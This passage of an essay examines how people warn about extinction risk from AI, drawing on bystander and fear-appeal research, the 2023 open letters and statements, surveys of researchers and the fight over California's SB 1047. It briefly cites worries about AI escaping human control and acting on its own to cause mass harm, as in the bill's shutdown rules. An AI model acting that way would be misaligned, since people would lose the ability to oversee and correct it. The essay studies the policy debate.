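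The classic evidence that people make this mistake comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then piped smoke into the room through a vent. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on LessWrong, gives the results:

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
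| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If the three students in each group had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have gone for help in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than 38%.

Latané and Darley tested only eight groups of three students, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Later research supports the general pattern, but with limits. In 1981, Latané and Steve Nida compared how often lone bystanders helped in an emergency with how often at least one member of a group did. Groups did worse when their members could fully see and hear one another. When communication was restricted, someone would have helped in an estimated 89% of groups, compared with 84% of lone bystanders (or 82%, by a later recalculation). This suggests that seeing other people stay calm discourages helping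 more than knowing that they are there. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found a small-to-medium effect (a standardised difference of 0.35). The effect was weaker in emergencies that people perceived as dangerous. Before 2022, the danger from AI was distant and easy to explain away, so it was more like a little smoke from a vent than a visible fire.

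### Waiting for a fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the experiment to AI in an essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) He thought the students did not want to look panicky, so each tried to appear calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same.

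Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weak evidence of a fire. He could not remember an alarm that had gone off because of a real fire, and he thought smoke coming from under a door was better evidence. But an alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone knows that it is now acceptable to leave and that everyone else knows it too.

He argued that no advance in AI would serve the same purpose, because people could always dispute what it meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, one lesson was that chess is easier for machines than people had thought. Experts would keep calling AGI distant until they could see how to build it, and their impressions were a poor guide. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. People who waited for permission to worry would wait too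 long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted his conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

Yudkowsky also suggested a test for people who felt too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years would imagine that everyone else on Earth agrees with that figure and thinks it is right to act on it. If the person's hesitation disappears, uncertainty wasn't the reason for it.

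As evidence that experts' public confidence was partly a social performance, he described a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers can be confident that AGI is far off without knowing which tasks AI will be able to do in the next two years.

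Grace (2021) agreed that people act less cautiously when they fear looking afraid, but doubted that they need anything like a fire alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real alarm rang and people in groups stayed in their seats. Societies have also responded to dangers without everyone coming to agree at once. In the 1970s, a few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread despite opposition, until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss restrictions.

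Grace thinks concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks casually whether anyone else can smell something, and another frowns and goes to look. Conversation can also make concern fade. She was once standing in a foreign square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly looked it up on her phone. A woman in the filmed experiment said she had been looking for even the slightest reaction from someone else. If she is typical, one person willing to sound worried may be enough to get others to act.

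A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, saw remarkably little evidence that people coordinate effectively before a disaster, and pointed to COVID-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. That list leaves out disasters that people prevented, which are much harder to notice. But the objection is serious for AI, where people may not get a second chance.

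Grace also questioned whether the students were hiding their fear at all. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two guessed that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They may have been fooling themselves, or the others' calm may have convinced them. Grace noticed that she would be similarly reluctant to wear a cape in public, or to run outside because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Neither would make her look frightened, so the underlying fear may be of standing out. In that case, people who worry about AI would find it easier to speak when they can point to something other than their own judgment, such as a survey of researchers or a startling new system.

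### When everyone thinks they are alone

The three real students who sat in the smoke together may have been affected by pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks the others do not. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in the AI debate. People hide what they think, and each knows that their own calm is an act but takes everyone else's at face value. Each then concludes that their view is unusual and keeps hiding it, which misleads the others in turn.

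Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this among students at Princeton in 1993. They asked 132 students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt, on a scale from 1 to 11. On average, the students rated themselves at 5.3 and the average student at 7.0. Some may have understated their own comfort to make a good impression, but another study by Prentice and Miller suggests that the misperception had consequences. Over a semester, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was normal, though women's did not.

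Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found something similar with climate change in 2016. Concerned people were less willing to discuss it if they underestimated how many others shared their concern. When the researchers corrected this mistake in a second study, participants became more willing to talk. People had kept quiet because they expected to seem less competent, not because they expected others to dislike them. That is very close to the fear of being taken for a crank over AI. However, the participants only reported how willing they would be to talk, and they may still have kept quiet in real conversations.

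In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related theory, the spiral of silence, to explain how silence spreads over time. She argued that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining support. They talk more when they think their side is winning and less when they think it is losing. The losing opinion then seems rarer than it is, and more of its supporters fall silent. The spiral can start even when people correctly see that they are in a minority, because their silence makes the minority look smaller still.

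On average, people are only slightly more willing to express an opinion when they think others share it. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.10 between the two. If half of people feel supported and half speak up, about 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of the rest. A 1997 meta-analysis had found a correlation of only about 0.05. In the 2018 analysis, the effect was no weaker online than in person, and was strongest (0.34) when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. An AI researcher may therefore care much less about what the public thinks than about what colleagues think. A correlation at one moment also doesn't show that silence spreads, because showing that would require following the same people over time.

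It is unclear whether AI researchers suffered from pluralistic ignorance before 2023. Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, which doesn't fit well with the dismissive panel Yudkowsky described. But to demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, a survey would also have to show that researchers underestimated their colleagues' concern. Some may instead have stayed quiet because they thought a small risk in the distant future was somebody else's problem.

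### Does embarrassment itself put listeners off?

None of these experiments tests whether a warning fails because the speaker seems embarrassed by it. The actors in the smoke-filled room ignored the smoke and gave no warning. Geiger and Swim studied why people don't speak, rather than how listeners react when they do. The experiments on hesitant witnesses and timid quiz partners come closer, but they didn't separate embarrassment from doubt and nerves. Soares's 2025 claim about shame is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence.

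In 2012, however, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Dacher Keltner reported that observers trusted people who showed embarrassment more than people who did not, and judged them to be more generous and cooperative. But those people were embarrassed about things like a social blunder, not about a claim they wanted others to accept. An advocate who blushes after knocking over a glass of water may seem more likeable, but if they apologise before mentioning extinction, a listener could reasonably infer that sensible people find the idea silly. To separate these reactions, researchers would need to vary what the speaker was embarrassed about while keeping the argument and the speaker's stated certainty the same, which nobody seems to have done for AI risk.

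### The turn in 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend, and would not even try very hard. He proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds adds the same dignity whether they start at one to a million or one to ten, so improving a nearly hopeless situation could still be worthwhile.

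This was very blunt, but the date gave him some deniability. In a list of questions and answers at the end, Yudkowsky agreed that the post was an April Fool's joke, then immediately cast doubt on that answer. The post was a little like the jokes about the bang in the square, except that it left readers in no doubt about what worried him. He also wasn't trying to win over the public. Grace quotes him as saying that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

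Grace had more hope for persuasion. In December 2022 she argued that people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down without much thought, and she agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She said they had been willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, but thought it unrealistic to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She also noted that societies had held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning.

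She also doubted that the argument was too strange for ordinary people. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including Uber drivers and a makeup artist who ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI. A driver loses nothing by agreeing with a passenger, so these conversations are weak evidence of what people would vote for or give up. But many people had kept quiet because they assumed most listeners would find the idea absurd, and the conversations do count against that assumption.

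To answer the argument about a race, Grace used a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build advanced AI, at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a chance p that everything is destroyed, in which case both players lose 10. If the other player holds back, a player who builds can expect

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

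while holding back gives 0. If the other player builds, building gives −1 − 10p and holding back gives −10.

Grace worked through the case where p is 50%, in which each player does best by copying the other. The same payoffs show what happens at other values. Below 45%, building always pays. Between 45% and 90%, each player should hold back if the other does. Above 90%, neither should build at all. The numbers are made up, as Grace stresses, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower threshold drops to about 8%, within the range that the median researcher gave. (The upper one stays at 90%, because a player who holds back still faces the other's risk.)

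The players' choices depend on what they believe p to be. If a warning convinces rivals that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous, building is always their best choice, so cautious talk about milder risks could make a race worse. If it also convinces them of the danger, they have a reason to stop, but unless they think disaster is almost certain, they would still need to trust the other side to stop too.

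## The public warnings of 2023 and whether alarm works

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried it within months. Advocates who had feared sounding like science fiction could now point to a capable AI system that the public had used. The first warning to reach a large audience was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 31,810 people eventually signed.

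The letter was only partly explicit about existential risk. Its questions covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and the word "extinction" does not appear. People with different worries could therefore sign, but the mixture didn't satisfy those who cared most about present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose paper is the first cited in the letter, dismissed it as hype that ignored the damage AI was already doing. Musk's signature was poor evidence of alarm, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

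Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article published by *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The next day a Fox News reporter read out the prediction at a White House briefing, and people laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, remarked on the reporter's delivery before describing what the administration was already doing about AI.

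Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work that made modern AI possible. On 1 May, *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. Leaving a job at 75 is fairly weak evidence of conviction, and he said Google had acted responsibly. But he also said that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would say without meaning it.

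A Senate hearing two weeks later showed how easily a warning can be softened. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old line by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not stated his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but he still did not mention extinction.

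### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, Altman signed a 22-word statement that was clearly about extinction rather than jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the statement, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The one-sentence statement gave no date, probability, policy or account of how AI might kill anyone. Longer arguments had offered all of these, and readers could reject any of them. People who disagreed about pausing AI could sign the same sentence, and newspapers could print it in full. The preamble was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, that a succinct statement might overcome this, and that the statement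 was also meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no advance in AI would work as a fire alarm, but the list of signatories came closer to being one.

The range of signatories also made the idea harder to dismiss. They included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, so the worry was not limited to outsiders. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, which showed that it was not limited to the industry's opponents. Signatures from professors at Chinese universities made it harder to call this a purely Western concern. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, whereas the pause letter had briefly carried fake ones, including Xi Jinping's. In *Statement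 on AI Risk*, Zuckerman called such a broad coalition "a somewhat historic first" for public engagement with a specific technology.

But someone who put the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who put it at 90%, so readers could not tell from the list how worried the signatories were. Signing also did not oblige the company heads to do anything, and they kept building AI. Some critics saw the statement as an advertisement for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that would shut out smaller rivals. A statement that made a demand would have tested the signatories harder. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short one that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people signed it, but the leading companies' chief executives did not.

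### What the public and politicians said

The center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Reuters and Ipsos had run that poll in mid-May, so the statement cannot have caused the result. In April, YouGov had asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat. The wording may explain the difference, since someone who expects mass unemployment but not extinction could still say that AI threatens humanity's future.

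In early June the research group Rethink Priorities showed American adults the new statement, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed most often said that other problems mattered more. Agreement did not mean that people ranked AI highly, either. When the same group asked in April which of several causes was most likely to wipe out humanity, about 4% chose AI and about 42% chose nuclear war. (By September 2026, a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).)

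Trust may affect whether people who worry about AI support regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of slowing it down and of banning some kinds of it. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. These are correlations, but they suggest that someone convinced of the danger by a warning could still oppose regulation because they distrust the regulator.

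Politicians took the May statement more seriously than the *TIME* article. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced first. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament. Sunak also quoted it in an October speech before his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction.

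The statement's good signatories probably helped change Jean-Pierre's tone, but they may not have been the only reason. Yudkowsky had also written about airstrikes, and by the end of May Hinton had been in the news for a month. Advocates later used the statement in meetings with lawmakers, which provide more direct evidence of how people responded.

Less prominent officials changed their minds too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023.

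| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

ChatGPT and the warnings both came between the two surveys, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The officials' specific worries were mostly about nearer-term problems, such as surveillance (83% expected more of it) and misinformation (69%). And 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which may be one reason it matters so much who signs a statement.

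### How far experts agree

Advocates often say that fear of extinction is not a fringe view among AI researchers, and they usually cite the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues. Kestin and Soares explain that this figure comes from respondents who were asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents saw different versions of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% on three of the four versions and 10% on the other.

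In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and its connection to effective altruism, a movement that was already worried about AI. AI Impacts replied that every respondent had also answered a similar question about "extremely bad outcomes", and that the answers were consistent. A quirk in one question's wording therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but all the versions could share a bias. People asked for the probability of something they have hardly thought about may pick a small round number like 5%. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who cared about the subject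 may have been more likely to reply.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and had them answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. This can be consistent with the first survey, which measured what researchers believed, because the second measured something closer to what they prioritized.

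In May and June 2026, forecasters in a long-running panel considered a more precise event: a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median AI expert's probabilities:

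| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 5% from 2023. They count a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction, but exclude a permanent loss of control that kills few people. The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the general public gave 35%. On that question, at least, alarm had not made the public more worried than the experts.

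In the most recent survey of AI researchers, more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Someone could want this without expecting extinction, but such broad support makes it hard to call the concern fringe. An advocate can truthfully say that many AI researchers think there is a real chance of catastrophe, but it would be false to say that most experts expect AI to kill us, and a staffer could quickly find that out.

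### Whether fear paralyses people

Psychologists were debating the effects of frightening messages long before ChatGPT. One theory holds that fear motivates people up to a point, but that they avoid or disparage a message that is too frightening. If that were true, mentioning extinction might be about the worst way for an advocate to persuade people.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and other theories by combining 127 articles covering 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, and high levels of fear worked no worse than moderate ones. The message mentioned death in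 89 of the 248 samples, but this did not produce the defensive effects that some psychologists had predicted.

That counts against one explanation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which argues that extinction messages fail to mobilise people partly because people want to avoid thinking about death. The evidence better supports another of its explanations, that stories about extinction contain nothing listeners can connect to themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages worked better when they stressed the listener's own risk as well as the severity of the harm. One breast cancer leaflet, for example, gave the statistics and then added "You also run that risk!" A warning about "humanity" conveys severe harm, but listeners may not feel that it applies to them personally.

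Messages also worked better when they told people that they could do what was recommended, or that doing it would help. Messages without this were weaker but not harmful. A doctor can tell a smoker to quit, but a voter who hears that AI may kill everyone has no equivalent action to take. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, offered some hope when he announced the statement by pointing out that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post offered almost none. A senator can do much more about AI than a voter, so the same frightening speech might work better in a Senate office than on television, but that is a guess.

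Most of the research is about health, and it shows changes in what people think better than changes in what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and fear made no difference in that study. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against relying on fear alone. She also noted that the studies they analyzed compared more and less frightening content, rather than frightened and calm people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the view of some psychologists who still reject fear appeals altogether, because they think fear makes people defensive and works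 only in very rare cases.

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because no individual can fix it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the effects of climate change, while a control group read a literary passage. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

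The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest effect in the trial. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees planted. Making climate change feel closer to home increased belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but the gains were only 2.3% and 2.6%.

The same message made people more willing to talk about the problem but less willing to work on it. Fear may not be the reason, because writing to a future generation and an appeal to work together also appeared to reduce tree planting, and neither is especially frightening. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other approaches now seemed to increase planting. The trial gives advocates a good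 reason not to judge a warning by how widely people share it, but it does not show that fear stops people from acting.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint that attention is limited and talk of doomsday takes up too much of it.

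Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

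The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, when they should have fallen if worry about extinction displaced other worries. The rise was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, where it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

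One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of significance after correction, and in the larger third experiment it was 0.11 points in the other direction. In every group of that third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

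These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that the wealthy people who promote the existential framing can overlook suffering in poorer countries, a claim that an experiment on American and British readers cannot test.

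The warnings about extinction don't seem to have crowded other concerns about AI out of government policy in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October set safety standards for powerful AI and also included protections for citizens and workers. Still, nobody knows what the order would have contained if the extinction statement had never appeared.

### If the dates pass

Some people who feared extinction from AI were uneasy about the success of the 2023 warnings. In the middle of that year, one of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the warnings might have been "too successful too soon". The writer thought that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, but that the public was hearing something much more urgent. Hinton, for example, had spoken of 5 to 20 years. The writer imagined that people in 2028 would look back at a technology that had brought many benefits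 and some ordinary harms, decide that the panic had been silly, and stop listening just as the real danger began.

The writer wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade, but that preparations had to start now. The writer also advised them not to antagonise people who worried about present harms, since those people might well look right in five years. One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the early warnings had been foolish. Another thought these advances would make matters worse, because people would enjoy the benefits, see no catastrophe and conclude that the "doomers" had cried wolf.

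So far the first commenter has been closer to the truth. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that by September 2026, lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were asking why companies were racing to build something their own researchers thought might destroy humanity. But the post was about 2028, when Hinton's range begins, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. The pause letter and the May statement gave no date for a catastrophe, so the absence of one so far doesn't refute them either.

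When a date passes without catastrophe, the credibility an advocate loses depends on the probability they gave. Take a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that an advocate is right about AI. If the advocate gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, which is the expert panel's median for rapid progress, reaching 2031 safely should lower the listener's 10% only to 9.9%. If the advocate said 50%, it should fall to about 5%, and if the advocate said 95%, to about 0.6%. Real listeners may be less forgiving. Many will remember only that somebody warned of extinction and it didn't happen, which will most likely remain true even if AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century.

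## Modest bills and plain warnings: the dispute over California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Safety built its 2023 statement around the word "extinction". Within a year, its political arm was co-sponsoring a California bill that described the danger without using the word. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, outlined the bill in September 2023 and introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its supporters still disagree about whether it was too bold or too timid.

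### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train, plus expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, the bill required a company to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety plan with tests for whether it might cause "critical harm". The bill barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and gave companies 72 hours to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general.

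The attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. The penalty for a first violation that hurt someone or created an imminent danger could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for the cheapest models covered. The penalty for later violations could be up to 30%.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. In their findings, the legislators warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might help people create weapons of mass destruction. Human extinction would have met the definition, as would much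 smaller harms, but neither the definition nor the findings mentioned it.

The committees that examined the bill described the risk more openly. In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) referred to "existential risks" and quoted the extinction statement in full. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) recommended the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase taken from an open letter by current and former AI company employees. Legislators who read only the bill, and not these briefings, might therefore have missed what worried many of its supporters.

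Wiener changed the bill several times, mostly to answer critics.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards and don't train if an unreasonable risk remains | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Who gets the paperwork | A new Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a new board | The attorney general |
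| Perjury penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that the August changes dropped the new division and took account of requests from Anthropic. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute, who opposed the bill, thought the changes were more about optics than substance. But not every change weakened the bill, since the final version brought the audits forward by two years and required companies to publish their safety plans.

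### The opposition and the veto

Wiener called his bill "common-sense, light-touch" legislation, Fortune (2024) reported, but its opponents still talked about existential risk. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade group NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research that models like ChatGPT posed no existential threat. Pluribus News ran a story headlined *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test*.

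Wiener (2024) wrote to Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about the Terminator. Whatever people thought of such risks, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He pointed instead to engineered viruses and to cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks.

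Extinction came up in the debate even though the bill didn't mention it. Leaving it out may even have put Wiener in an awkward position, because he had to answer for a fear he had declined to defend. But he may simply have meant what he wrote, since plenty of people worry about AI-assisted bioweapons apart from any risk of extinction.

Softening the bill also didn't satisfy its best-known critics in Congress. After the August changes, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" but still urged the Assembly to reject it, partly because they thought the science of AI safety was too immature and that Congress should handle the matter. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records final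 votes of 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, so Senate opposition grew while the bill got milder. But lobbying had also become much fiercer by then, and the bill might have lost more votes without the changes.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face stringent standards even when doing basic things. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

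### Two readings of one veto

In his 2025 MIRI essay, Soares recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand strong, enforceable rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was completely wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that weakening it a little more might have saved it.

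Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China", and J.D. Vance, then also a senator, saying that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". To Soares, these remarks showed that politicians saw this as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He found this unsurprising, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports, and such a small request looks suspicious when the claimed danger is so large.

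SB 1047 went further than Soares suggests when he describes it as a bill that more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. It also included a shutdown requirement, audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Newsom called its standards stringent.

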